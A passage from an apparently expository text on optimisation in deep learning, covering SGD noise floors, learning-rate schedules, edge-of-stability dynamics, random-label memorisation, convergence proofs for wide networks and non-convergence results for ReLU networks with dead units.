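Halving the learning rate roughly halves the noise floor and doubles the number of steps needed to reach it. Making the batch ten times larger lowers the floor by almost the same amount as making the learning rate ten times smaller, and uses about as many examples. The larger batch is still faster in practice because a computer can process its examples in parallel.

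### Learning rates that shrink

Training can progress quickly and still reach a low loss if the learning rate starts high and then falls. Robbins and Monro worked out in the 1950s how quickly it may fall. The learning rates must sum to infinity, so that the weights can travel any distance, and their squares must have a finite sum, so that the gradient noise does not keep accumulating.

The rate ηₖ = 1/k meets both conditions. On the two-example loss, it makes wₖ exactly the average of the first k values drawn. The excess loss is then 1/(2k), which is 0.001 after 500 steps and 0.000001 after 500,000. The rate 1/k² falls too fast. Its sum is finite, so the weight keeps half the influence of the first example drawn, however long training runs.

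Practitioners often cut the learning rate in stages. A standard recipe for image classifiers starts at 0.1 and divides it by ten every 30 epochs. The loss levels off within each stage and drops after each cut, as it would if gradient noise kept the loss above a floor that is lower at smaller learning rates.

*The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, by Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, reviews the classical results for non-convex losses. If the learning rate shrinks in a way that meets the Robbins–Monro conditions, SGD converges and almost surely avoids saddle points, barring degenerate cases. It therefore ends at a local minimum, which may not be the global one. With a constant learning rate, SGD does not converge but keeps moving, spending most of its time near stationary points.

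Adam has a separate step size for each weight, but it doesn't settle at a point either if the learning rate and batch size stay constant. Dereich, Graeber and Jentzen (2024), in *Non-convergence of Adam and other adaptive stochastic gradient descent optimization methods*, proved that on a simple quadratic loss, neither SGD nor Adam converges to any point unless η²/B goes to zero, which requires a shrinking learning rate η or a growing batch size B. They extended the result for Adam to deep networks with smooth activations and squared loss, provided that the lowest achievable average loss is above zero.

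### When the noise disappears

The noise comes from differences between the gradients of individual examples. If some setting of the weights fits every example exactly, those gradients are all zero there, so the noise vanishes.

Suppose the two examples have the losses ½·(0.5)·w² and ½·(1.5)·w². Both are zero at w = 0, and their average is ½w², as before. The gradient is now 0.5w or 1.5w, so its error is ±0.5w, which shrinks as the weight approaches zero. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 and a batch of one, each step multiplies the weight by 0.95 or 0.85, so the loss has no noise floor. After 100 steps, the average excess loss is about a billionth of its starting value.

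So a constant learning rate prevents stochastic gradient descent from converging only if some individual examples still have nonzero gradients at the minimum. The next section covers how often real networks fit every example.

### Steps too long for the curvature

The formula for the noise floor breaks down when ηλ reaches 2, where its denominator is zero. The second cause is this instability, which occurs even without noise. Gradient descent on ½λw² multiplies the weight by 1 − ηλ at each step. With η = 0.1, a curvature λ of 10 takes the weight to the minimum in one step. A curvature of 15 multiplies it by −0.5, so the weight jumps from side to side but still converges. At 20 it jumps between the same two points forever, and at 21 its magnitude grows by 10% per step, or nearly 14,000-fold in 100 steps.

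The threshold is therefore a curvature of 2/η. With many weights, the direction with the largest curvature becomes unstable first. That curvature, the top eigenvalue of the Hessian, is called the sharpness.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found that the sharpness usually reaches 2/η during training, although textbook analyses assume it stays below that threshold. They used full-batch gradient descent, which has no batch noise. In one experiment, they trained a network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with η = 0.01, so the threshold was 200. The sharpness rose until it reached 200, a tendency they call progressive sharpening. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked. But training did not diverge. The sharpness stayed at or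 just above 200, while the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over the long run. They call this regime the edge of stability.

One experiment tested whether the learning rate was holding the sharpness down by cutting the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 in the middle of a run. The sharpness started to rise at once and stopped rising when training was back at the edge of stability. The same behaviour appeared in eleven architectures on CIFAR-10 and in a small Transformer, the type of network used in today's language models. With the common form of momentum, which adds a fraction β of the previous step to the new one, the sharpness threshold for learning rate η is (2 + 2β)/η, or 3.8/η for β = 0.9. Very wide networks sharpen less, though, and with cross-entropy the sharpness usually falls again late in training, when predictions become confident.

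A small enough learning rate would avoid the edge, but training would take far more steps. For a standard image network called VGG, Cohen and colleagues followed the path that infinitely small steps would take, and the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. To stay stable along this path, the learning rate would have to be below 0.0009, and training would need at least 16,622 steps. At a rate of 0.16, the same network finished training in 329 steps.

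### Why training does not blow up

On a quadratic loss, a sharpness above 2/η means divergence. Networks avoid it because their curvature varies from place to place, and a two-weight example shows how. Take the loss

L(x, y) = ½yx² − 0.02y

This is a valley along the line x = 0. Its curvature across the valley is y, and its floor slopes down towards larger y, where the valley is narrower. Gradient descent updates the weights by

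x ← (1 − ηy)·x and y ← y + η·(0.02 − ½x²)

With η = 0.1, the threshold is y = 20. While x is small, y grows a little at each step, which is progressive sharpening. Once y passes 20, x changes sign at each step and |x| grows. When |x| exceeds 0.2, the bracket in the second update turns negative, so y falls. When y drops back below 20, |x| shrinks and the cycle starts again.

The two effects balance at y = 20 and x = ±0.2. Without any randomness, each step then takes x from 0.2 to −0.2 or back and leaves y unchanged. The slope in x is 4 or −4 at these points, so the gradient is never zero, and the loss stays 0.4 above the valley floor.

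Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain the general mechanism, building on earlier work by Damian. Let the weights be a distance x from the middle of the valley along the sharpest direction u, and let S be the sharpness. The gradient is then approximately

∇L(w̄ + xu) ≈ ∇L(w̄) + xS·u + ½x²·∇S

where w̄ is the middle of the valley. The second term causes the oscillation. The third means that every step also moves downhill on the sharpness itself, and more strongly the larger the oscillation is.

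They averaged out the oscillation to get a smooth path, the central flow, which follows the downhill direction of the loss but leaves out movement that would push the sharpness past 2/η. In the two-weight example, the only way down is towards a sharper valley, so progress stops at y = 20. A real network has many other directions in which the loss can keep falling. The derivation is informal, but in their experiments the central flow stayed close to the actual weights over long runs, whereas the path for infinitely small steps drifted away. The measured training loss is the loss on the central flow plus an extra amount due to the oscillation.

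Several papers develop this theory. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) identifies a regime in which the valley is very steep, the learning rate is correspondingly small, and the central flow is the formal limit of gradient descent. *Edge Flow* (2026) adds a separate equation for the size of the oscillation, which lets the oscillation lag behind the sharpness. This reproduces the overshoot that occurs when the sharpness first reaches the threshold, which the central flow smooths away. *Rod Flow* (2026) treats two successive settings of the weights as the ends of a rod and tracks the rod's midpoint and length.

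In November 2026, Regis and Chewi (2026), in *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling*, derived both the central flow and the rod flow from one function of two weight settings, which Litman had introduced:

A(w, w′) = L(w) + L(w′) − ‖w − w′‖²/(2η)

Its slope with respect to w is zero exactly when a gradient step from w lands on w′, and its slope with respect to w′ is zero when a step from w′ lands on w. So both slopes are zero either at a stationary point of the loss, where w = w′, or at a pair of points that gradient descent alternates between forever, such as x = ±0.2 above. The central flow is the rod flow averaged over a longer time. Regis and Chewi extended both flows to momentum and Adam, and the flows tracked the real optimisers on several architectures. Nobody has explained why networks sharpen.

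### Can gradient descent at the edge still converge?

Gradient descent can converge if it reaches a flat enough minimum. *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Ahn, Zhang and Sra, 2022) proves under mild conditions that, from almost any start, gradient descent with learning rate η does not converge to a stationary point whose sharpness is above 2/η. A given learning rate can therefore rule out convergence to some global minima.

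They also give an example where gradient descent finds another minimum. The loss (θ₁·tanh θ₂)² is zero all along the line θ₂ = 0, where its sharpness is 2θ₁². They started at θ₁ = 13, θ₂ = 0.01 with a learning rate of 2/150. The sharpness there is about 338, more than twice the threshold of 150. Gradient descent oscillated, moved along the line and converged near θ₁ = 8.7, where the sharpness is about 150. Without the tanh, the same run diverged.

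Sometimes the objective has no minimum. Many networks have normalisation layers, which rescale their inputs to a standard size, so multiplying certain weights by a positive constant doesn't change the output. If training also penalises the squared weights, the penalty always pulls those weights towards zero, and the gradient of the training loss never counteracts this. Ahn and colleagues point out that the full gradient can then be zero only if those weights are zero. The first section's argument that a penalised objective has a minimum does not apply here, because the layer's output is undefined when those weights are zero. In practice, programmers add a tiny constant to prevent division by zero. This creates stationary points, but they are extremely sharp.

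### The edge with random batches

Most training uses small batches, and the sharpness of the full training loss then usually stays below 2/η. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) argues that batch sharpness reaches this threshold instead. Batch sharpness is the curvature of a batch's own loss along that batch's gradient, suitably averaged over batches. If it is clearly above 2/η, the batch gradients grow exponentially at first, even if the sharpness of the full loss is below 2/η.

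*SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) measured full-batch sharpness and batch sharpness with a threshold of 200. At a batch size of 100, the full-batch sharpness settled at about 200, compared with 208 for gradient descent, and the batch sharpness reached about 183. These results agree only roughly with the theory. At a batch size of 2,000, both were close to the value for gradient descent. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) reports a similar edge for SGD with momentum, and its location depends on the batch size. So both causes operate at once in ordinary training, and it is hard to attribute a given movement of the weights to one of them.

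### The loss levels off but the gradient does not vanish

In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether large networks end up at stationary points, where the full gradient of the training loss is zero. They trained ResNet-101, a 101-layer image classifier, on ImageNet and tracked the training loss, the norm (length) of its full gradient, and the noise, measured as the typical distance between one example's gradient and the full gradient.

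They first used the standard schedule, which divides the learning rate by ten every 30 epochs. Within each stage the loss levelled off, but the gradient norm stayed roughly the same, and the noise increased over the run. They then trained for 90 epochs at constant rates of 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001. The gradient norm did not approach zero in any of these runs, and the lower rates gave larger gradient norms, more noise and higher sharpness. To check whether the runs were too short, they repeated the one at 0.01 for 300 epochs and saw no clear progress after about 50.

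To test whether the result was specific to ResNet-101 and ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues also trained Transformer-XL, a language model, on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They used three constant learning rates and one that fell gradually, and again the loss levelled off without the gradient vanishing. Because they regard Transformer-XL as differentiable, they concluded that the kink of ReLU units at zero, where the gradient jumps, is not the cause either. But the standard Transformer-XL code also uses ReLU units, so this experiment does not rule out the kinks.

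Another objection is that measuring a gradient on a sample of the data adds noise, which inflates its norm. On ImageNet, the estimated norm fell from 2.68 to 0.70 as the sample grew, but it had almost stopped falling by about 160,000 images, the sample size used in the study.

Their explanation starts from a loss with two weights, 100·sin θ₁·sin θ₂. Its curvature is never above 100, so learning rates below 0.02 are safe. At 0.01, gradient descent quickly reached a stationary point. At 0.04, it ended up moving among a few points indefinitely. The loss kept changing from step to step, but its average over time settled. The average gradient norm also settled, at a value above zero.

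The ImageNet runs were similar. The loss averaged over each epoch formed a smooth curve, but the loss at the last step of each epoch was jagged. An averaged loss curve can therefore look flat while the weights are still moving.

The reason the loss stops falling is a balance. Each step lowers the loss in proportion to the squared gradient norm, but also raises it because the gradient changes along the step. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, up to a constant factor, the two cancel when

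(gradient norm)² ≈ η × sharpness × (average squared length of the batch gradient)

On the one-weight loss, the exact version of this balance gives the noise floor. If the sharpness stayed fixed, a smaller learning rate would lead to a smaller gradient. At the edge of stability, however, the sharpness rises as the learning rate falls, so their product hardly changes. This may be why lower learning rates did not bring the ImageNet runs closer to a stationary point.

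### A distribution that stays the same

Zhang and colleagues propose describing the end of training by a distribution of weights instead of a single point. An invariant measure is a probability distribution that a training step leaves unchanged. In the two-weight valley, the distribution with half its probability on x = 0.2 and half on x = −0.2 is invariant because each step swaps the two halves, even though every individual run keeps moving. For the noisy quadratic loss, the invariant measure is centered on the minimum and has variance ηs²/(λ(2 − ηλ)).

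Zhang and colleagues proved that the average change in the loss per step goes to zero for networks trained with a penalty on the squared weights, given small enough starting weights. This is weaker than it may sound, because the average change over n steps is the total change divided by n, which goes to zero whenever the loss stays bounded. Most of the proof shows that the weights stay bounded. The theorem doesn't give the final loss, and they note that the time average need not converge in systems of this kind. They also proved that once a run has reached an invariant measure with a non-zero gradient, a sufficiently smaller learning rate lowers the expected loss at the next step. This fits the drop in loss after each scheduled cut in the learning rate, but the result covers only that one step.

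*Is Stochastic Gradient Descent Effective?* (Barbieri, Bonforte and Ibarrondo, 2025) proves that a continuous-time approximation of SGD has an invariant measure if the loss rises steeply enough far from the origin. Convergence to that measure is harder to prove, because in a network with more weights than examples the noise does not act in every direction.

### The CIFAR-10 exception and newer tests

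In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a much smaller data set that the network can fit, and the gradient norm did go to zero. They expected this because, with cross-entropy, a training loss near zero implies a gradient near zero as long as the weights stay bounded. If the network gives the correct label a probability p, the loss is −log p, and its slope with respect to the correct label's score has size 1 − p, which is never larger than −log p.

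The weights can keep moving even when the gradient is close to zero. Lipton (2016), in *Stuck in a What?*, trained networks of about 820,000 weights on the MNIST digits for 200 epochs. The networks made no errors on the training set by epoch 100, but their weights kept moving through a flat region. Dropout and a weight penalty, both active during training, may have caused some of this movement.

Tran, Zhang and Cutkosky (2024), in *Empirical Tests of Optimization Assumptions in Deep Learning*, repeated the gradient test on more tasks, with learning rates that decreased during training. The gradient norm fell for an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and for the language model BERT trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam. It hardly fell for the language model GPT-2 and rose for the ResNet on ImageNet, although the loss improved in both cases. So the 2022 finding holds for some large tasks but not all,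 and CIFAR-10 is again an exception.

Tran and colleagues also checked whether each step went past the lowest point in its direction. They took the dot product of the step and the gradient at its end point. On a quadratic loss, this is positive when the curvature along the step exceeds 1/η. The average was positive in almost every deep-learning experiment. The one exception was GPT-2 trained on the Pile, a text collection, where the average became positive when they shuffled the data. Overshooting is therefore normal, even in runs that make good progress.

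### Could noise find the global minimum in the end?

Since the noise keeps the weights moving, it might eventually carry them out of a bad local minimum and to the global one. Azizian and colleagues calculated how long this takes at a constant learning rate. The expected number of steps before SGD first gets close to a global minimum is roughly

exp(E/η)

where E depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. They proved upper and lower bounds that match this exponent when the learning rate is small.

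Azizian and colleagues give an example with a function of two variables that has three minima in a row, separated by two saddle points. The global minimum is at one end, and the run starts near the middle minimum. The minimum at the far end is deeper than the middle one. If the noise has variance σ² in every direction, a climb of height Δ adds 2Δ/σ² to the exponent. The easiest route crosses one saddle point to the global minimum, but some runs first fall into the far minimum and have to climb out. These runs take so long that they determine the average, so E is 2Δ/σ², where Δ is the height difference between the bottom of the far minimum and the saddle point next to the global minimum. Azizian and colleagues ran SGD 500 times at each of several learning rates η, and the average times grew exponentially with 1/η, close to the predicted rate.

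Under this formula, halving the learning rate squares the escape time. An escape that takes a thousand steps at one rate takes about a million at half that rate and about 10¹² at a quarter of it, which is beyond a realistic training budget. Increasing the batch size has the same effect because it reduces σ². Both changes lower the noise floor but make escape slower.

Rearranging the formula gives the highest barrier that SGD is likely to cross in T steps, which is about ½ησ²·ln T if we ignore everything but the exponent. For a million steps, the length of the BERT and GPT-2 runs by Tran and colleagues, that is 6.9ησ². With η = 0.1 and σ² = 1, the barrier can be about 0.69 high, or about 28 times the noise floor in a single direction. A billion steps raise this limit by only 50%, to about 1.04. The limit is also proportional to the learning rate, so a run that has already cut its rate a hundredfold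 can cross only very low barriers.

Barbieri and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for their continuous-time version of SGD. The weights first drift to a nearby local minimum and stay there for a while before noise lets them escape. They prove a lower bound on the escape time that grows in proportion to B/η and an upper bound that grows exponentially with B/η, which leaves a wide range of possible escape times. The upper bound requires noise in at least one direction that leads out of the minimum.

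Azizian and colleagues calculate how long a run takes to first reach the global minimum, but a run at a constant learning rate can leave again. Their earlier work found that, in the long run, the weights spend most of their time near local minima, and that both the loss and the noise determine which ones. That analysis assumes noise in every direction everywhere, including at the global minimum. If the global minimum fits every example, the noise vanishes there but not at a local minimum with a positive loss. A run could then leave the local minimum but would stay at the global one, provided the global minimum is flat enough for the learning rate. Azizian and colleagues leave this case to future work.

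They also proved that the exponent E is zero for every starting point if and only if the landscape has no spurious minima. The time to reach a global minimum then grows more slowly than exponentially as the learning rate falls. If a network is wide enough that training almost never meets a spurious minimum, training would not need noise to carry it over any barrier.

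## Do trained networks reach the lowest training loss?

Since the usual losses can't go below zero, a network that fits every training example closely must be near its lowest training loss. Image classifiers often fit their training data this closely, even when the labels are meaningless.

### Random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (not the Zhang and colleagues of the previous section) replaced every label in the CIFAR-10 training set with a random one. The set has 50,000 images in ten classes. The new labels have nothing to do with the images, so a network can only memorise them. The group trained several standard networks on these labels, with the same learning rates and other settings as for the true labels.

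A small version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels. AlexNet reached 99.82%, and a plain network with one hidden layer of 512 units reached 99.34%, getting about 330 images wrong. All three scored about 10% on test images, the same as guessing. Training took longer than with the true labels by only a small constant factor.

The networks could also fit images of pure random noise, and began to converge sooner on them than on photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise images are easier to separate because they differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of object do. On ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network learned 95.20% of the random labels. The researchers had not adjusted any settings for this task and thought some tuning might raise the figure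 to 100%.

An example counts as correct as soon as the right label has the highest score, even if its loss is well above zero. But with cross-entropy, 100% training accuracy implies that the infimum of the training loss is zero. Suppose there are ten classes and the right score leads every other score by at least 1 on every example. The loss is then at most log(1 + 9e⁻¹) = 1.46. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten increases the lead to at least 10, which lowers this bound to about 0.0004. The loss keeps falling as the weights grow but never reaches zero, as in the one-weight model of the first section.

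On ordinary data, partial information about the label helps gradient descent lower the loss, but these networks can fit the training set without it. They may need it to predict well on new images, but that concerns the true risk.

### Regularisers on and off

In the second part of the study, Zhang and colleagues used the true labels and switched regularisers off. On CIFAR-10 these were data augmentation (here, training on randomly cropped copies of the images) and a penalty on the squared weights. The table gives test accuracy for three settings. A dash marks a combination the study did not report.

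| Network | Both regularisers | Weight penalty only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 89.05% | 86.03% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without normalisation layers | – | 83.00% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 81.22% | 77.36% | 76.07% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | – | 53.35% | 52.39% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | – | 50.39% | 50.51% |

Training accuracy was at least 99.8% in all these runs, with or without regularisers. Regularisers raised test accuracy by at most about five percentage points, while the choice of network changed it by up to 35. Networks that fit the training set almost perfectly can therefore differ widely in accuracy on new images.

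On ImageNet, the regularisers did keep the Inception network from fully fitting its training set, and test accuracy was much higher with them. With augmentation, a weight penalty and dropout (which sets random units to zero at each training step), the network classified 92.18% of the training images and 77.84% of the test images correctly. With none of them, it reached 99.53% and 59.80%. Augmentation alone gave 72.95% on the test images.

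The group concluded that explicit regularisation may help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for a low error on new examples. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) also concludes from these experiments that good generalisation does not require regularisation. This is right in the sense that 59.80% accuracy is far above the 0.1% that guessing gives on ImageNet. But training without regularisation lowers accuracy by 18 points, so someone who wants the best classifier would still use it.

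Regularisers also do not reliably prevent memorisation. With dropout and a weight penalty, the ImageNet network still learned 91.18% of the random labels. A weight penalty stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10, but not the other networks.

### Enough weights for any labels

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples with d inputs each, as long as no two examples have the same inputs.

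The construction first projects each input onto a line, which takes d weights, and chooses the line so that no two examples land on the same spot. Suppose three examples land at 1, 2 and 3 and should have the outputs 5, −1 and 2. Place the kinks of three ReLU units at 0, 1 and 2:

h(z) = 5·ReLU(z) − 11·ReLU(z − 1) + 9·ReLU(z − 2)

Only the first unit is on at z = 1, so its outgoing weight must be 5. At z = 2 the first unit contributes 10 and the target is −1, so the second unit must contribute −11. At z = 3 the third unit makes up the difference between the target and the sum of the other two. Each new example adds one unit that doesn't change the outputs for earlier examples, so you can fit any number of examples this way. Fitting n examples takes n outgoing weights and n biases.

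For CIFAR-10 images, which the study cropped to 28 by 28 pixels in three colours, d is 2,352 and the formula gives 102,352 weights. The networks in the experiments had between 1.2 and 1.7 million weights, so it is unsurprising that some setting of them fits random labels, but the theorem does not explain why gradient descent finds one.

### Why gradient descent succeeds in very wide networks

Du, Poczós and colleagues (2018), in *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks*, proved that it does if the network is wide enough. They studied a network with one hidden layer of m ReLU units and squared loss:

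h(x) = (1/√m)·[a₁·ReLU(w₁·x) + … + aₘ·ReLU(wₘ·x)]

The incoming weights wᵣ start as independent standard normal numbers. Each outgoing weight aᵣ is randomly set to +1 or −1 and stays fixed, so training changes only the incoming weights. All inputs have length one.

The proof follows the network's outputs during training instead of its weights. Let uᵢ be the output on example i. With very small steps, it changes at the rate

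duᵢ/dt = Hᵢ₁(y₁ − u₁) + … + Hᵢₙ(yₙ − uₙ)

where Hᵢⱼ is the dot product of inputs i and j, times the share of units that are on for both. The entry Hᵢⱼ measures how much a step that corrects example j also moves the output on example i. If H stayed constant and all its eigenvalues were positive, every error would shrink to zero exponentially, for any labels. The non-convexity would not matter, because in terms of the outputs the problem would be a convex one.

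With two training examples and a very wide network at the start of training, each diagonal entry of H is ½ and the off-diagonal entry depends only on the angle between the inputs, so that angle determines the eigenvalues. If the inputs are perpendicular, the off-diagonal entry is zero and both eigenvalues are ½. At 10 degrees the smaller eigenvalue is 0.035, and at 1 degree it is 0.0029. The time it takes for the slowest part of the error to shrink to 1% is about 9 for perpendicular inputs, 130 at 10 degrees and 1,600 at 1 degree. That slowest part is the difference between the two errors, so a network takes a long time to give very similar inputs different labels, and it can never do so for identical inputs. Du and colleagues proved that the smallest eigenvalue, λ₀, is positive whenever no two training inputs are parallel.

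H changes during training because units switch on and off for particular examples, but in a wide network it changes very little. Each of the m units has a factor of 1/√m in its contribution to the output, so if they all move the right way, each needs to move only about 1/√m to change the output by 1. For 10,000 units, that is 0.01. The starting value of w·x is a standard normal number, and a move of 0.01 can change its sign only if it was within 0.01 of zero, which has a probability below 0.8%. Nearly every unit therefore stays on for the examples it was on for at the start. This is why people call the features (the outputs of the hidden units) almost frozen.

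So gradient descent reaches a global minimum very close to its random start. The spurious minima of the second section exist at any width, but the weights don't move far enough to reach them. Because the loss goes to zero, each example's gradient vanishes too, so gradient noise doesn't keep the loss above zero.

Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018), in *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, extended the result to deep networks and to SGD. When the width is polynomial in the number of examples and layers, SGD reaches 100% training accuracy in classification and reduces the training error towards zero exponentially fast in regression. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks*, proved a similar result for binary classification with many loss functions, again by showing that the weights stay close to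 their initial values.

### How wide is wide enough?

The width in the first of these proofs is absurd. Each unit may move by up to about n/(λ₀√m), and the proof needs this to be below about λ₀/n² to guarantee that H stays close to its starting value. Rearranging gives

m > n⁶/λ₀⁴

up to a constant factor, and the factor grows if you want a smaller chance of failure. For 1,000 examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸, and for the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 it is about 1.6 × 10²⁸. The division by λ₀⁴ makes the requirement larger still, because λ₀ is at most ½.

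Du and colleagues said they used the simplest probability bounds to keep the proof short, and expected others to lower the required width. They also trained networks of several widths, all necessarily far below 10¹⁸, on 1,000 random points with random labels. In wider networks, the loss fell faster, fewer units switched and the weights moved less, as the theory predicts.

Later proofs need much less overparametrization. *Improved Overparametrization Bounds for Global Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2022) reduces the amount required for SGD on networks with one hidden layer. *SGD Through the Lens of Kolmogorov Complexity* (2021) cites a proof for deep ReLU networks whose width grows only linearly with the number of examples, and another for networks with a single wide layer followed by narrower ones.

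A width proportional to n is feasible for small data sets, but people don't use networks that wide. The plain networks that memorised CIFAR-10 had 512 units per layer for 50,000 examples, about a hundredth of that width. The proofs show how gradient descent can reach a global minimum of a non-convex loss, but they don't cover the networks that were observed to do it. They also rely on features that barely change during training, whereas a practical network's features usually do change. Du and colleagues point out that you could also freeze the incoming weights and train only the outgoing ones. That is a convex problem with a minimum loss of zero for large m, but the network would then compute a different function, so reaching zero loss does not determine which solution you get.

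### Units that never switch on

All this seems to contradict the non-convergence theorem of Do and colleagues from the first section. According to that theorem, the probability that training reaches the lowest loss goes to zero as a ReLU network grows. The proof has three steps.

The first step concerns dead units in the first hidden layer. A dead unit computes ReLU(w·x + b), where w·x + b is negative for every possible input. As the first section explained, its gradient is zero, so it never switches on.

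The argument works for any optimiser that doesn't change a weight as long as all its gradients so far have been zero. Momentum adds up past gradients, so its update is zero. Adam's update is also zero, because it divides an average of past gradients by a measure of their size plus a small constant. Do and colleagues list SGD, momentum, Nesterov momentum, Adagrad, RMSprop, Adam, Adamax, AMSGrad and Nadam. AdamW isn't on the list because it shrinks weights even when their gradient is zero. But if it shrinks a unit's weights and bias by the same factor, w·x + b keeps its sign and the unit stays dead.

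The second step is to show that a wide network almost certainly starts with at least three dead units. If the network has a single input between −1 and 1, and w and b start as standard normal numbers, a unit is dead when b is below −|w|, which has probability ¼. The chance of having fewer than three dead units is 53% with 10 units, 9% with 20, and less than 1 in 10,000 with 50.

The third step shows that a network with three dead units can't have the lowest loss, unless the lowest loss is zero. For one hidden layer and squared loss, the argument is short. Let the network have a training loss L > 0. The loss is an average of squared errors, so at least one example has a squared error of L or more. Call its error e, meaning the desired output minus the actual one, and let its projection onto a suitable line be c. You can reset the three dead units to compute

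(e/δ)·[ReLU(z − c + δ) − 2·ReLU(z − c) + ReLU(z − c − δ)]

This is a narrow triangular spike with height e at z = c, and it is zero everywhere further than δ from c. If δ is small enough, the spike corrects the output on this one example and leaves the others unchanged. Resetting the dead units has no other effect on the output, since they contributed nothing before. The loss falls by at least L/n, so L was not the lowest possible. Gradient descent can never make this change because the dead units have no gradient. In deeper networks the spike also has to pass through the later layers, and much of the full proof deals with this.

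### How strong is the theorem?

The theorem allows any learning rates, even negative ones, and batches of any size. It requires a fully connected ReLU network with a single output, trained on squared loss, and the training inputs must all be different. The weights and biases must start at random, with biases that are not too small compared with the weights, so the theorem does not cover the common practice of starting all biases at zero.

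The width needed to make dead units almost certain also depends heavily on the number of inputs. With ten inputs between −1 and 1, a unit is dead only if b is below −(|w₁| + … + |w₁₀|), which happens to fewer than one unit in 70,000. With 784 inputs, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, the probability is below 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem still holds for such networks, since the width goes to infinity, but no network that anyone could build would be wide enough to make such a dead unit likely. Real networks have more dead units than this calculation suggests, because a unit also gets no gradient if it is off on every training example, which is much more likely than being off over the whole input range.

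A second argument leads to the same conclusion for deep, narrow networks. If all the weights and biases of a layer after the first start negative, the layer is dead: it always outputs zero, because the ReLU layer before it passes on only non-negative numbers. Training can then adjust only the network's constant output, as in the similar case in the second section. With two units per layer, a layer has 6 weights and biases, and all are negative with a probability of 1 in 64. In a network with 300 such layers, the chance that at least one is dead is about 99%. With ten units per layer, there are 110 weights and biases, and a network would need on the order of 10³³ layers for a dead layer to be likely.

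The theorem also gives little information about the size of the shortfall. The repair with the spike shows only that the loss of a network with three dead units is at least a fraction 1/(n − 1) above the lowest loss, which is 0.002% for 50,000 examples. The real shortfall may be much larger, but the argument does not show it. Do and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that if SGD does succeed, it must reach a loss that is "in some sense not too far away from the optimal empirical risk level".

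### Why both results hold

The third step of the proof breaks down if the lowest loss is zero, since a network that fits every example has no error left to repair. Do and colleagues therefore assume that the lowest loss is above zero with a probability that goes to one. Their bound for a network whose first hidden layer has m units makes the role of the assumption clear:

P(training reaches the lowest loss) ≤ (1/ϱ)·e^(−ϱm) + P(the lowest loss is zero)

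Here ϱ is a positive constant that doesn't depend on m. For a network that can interpolate its data, the last term is 1, so the bound holds for any probability and is uninformative.

A network with at least n units in its first hidden layer can fit n different inputs exactly, by the construction that adds one unit for each new example. The assumption that the lowest loss stays above zero therefore requires more examples than this layer has units, so the data set must grow with the network. Du and colleagues keep the data fixed and make the network wider. The theorems describe different limits and don't conflict. A very wide network may also have dead units, but it has enough live ones to do without them.

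Zhang and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 whose layers had far fewer units than there were training images, but the networks had 24 to 35 weights per image and most of them fitted every image. The lowest possible loss was effectively zero, so the non-convergence theorem doesn't apply to these networks, and in practice they came close to that loss. The theorem is relevant when a network is too small to fit its data, for example when it learns a complicated function from a continuous supply of new examples. A later section looks at language models.

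In this second regime, networks can miss the lowest loss even without dead units. Noise would keep SGD at a constant learning rate above the minimum, and some runs could end in spurious minima.

### The true risk

The 2025 theorem of Do and colleagues on the true risk can still apply to a network with zero training loss, because fitting a finite training set exactly does not make the true risk optimal. The theorem allows the lowest true risk to be zero, but it requires the best possible prediction to depend on the input. If the best prediction is the same for every input, a network needs to learn only a constant, and the paper cites a proof that SGD then reaches the lowest true risk with probability one.

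For a fixed architecture, the probability of missing the lowest risk can be tiny. Training can miss it, for example, when every unit in a layer starts dead. With one input between −1 and 1 and standard normal starting values, as before, this happens about once in a million runs for a hidden layer of ten units and about once in 10⁶⁰ runs for 100 units. It would also stop a large network from fitting its training set, which is one reason why the proofs for wide networks guarantee success only with high probability.

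The version for very deep networks, where the probability goes to one, requires the number of layers to grow exponentially with the square of the width, for the same reason that ten units per layer needed 10³³ layers. The same research group had earlier shown that the probability also goes to one for networks with one hidden layer as the width grows, under extra conditions on the target function and the inputs.

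### Smooth activations

All of these non-convergence proofs need an activation with a flat part, which GELU lacks. Its slope becomes tiny for very negative inputs but is not exactly zero over any range, so a GELU unit can't die in the strict sense. *Unified convergence analysis for gradient descent optimization methods* (Ibragimov and Jentzen, 2026) covers networks with analytic activations (those that a power series describes around every point), such as GELU and softplus. It proves that the weights converge to a stationary point if they stay bounded and the learning rate shrinks at a suitable speed. The result holds for eleven optimisers, including gradient descent with momentum and Adam.

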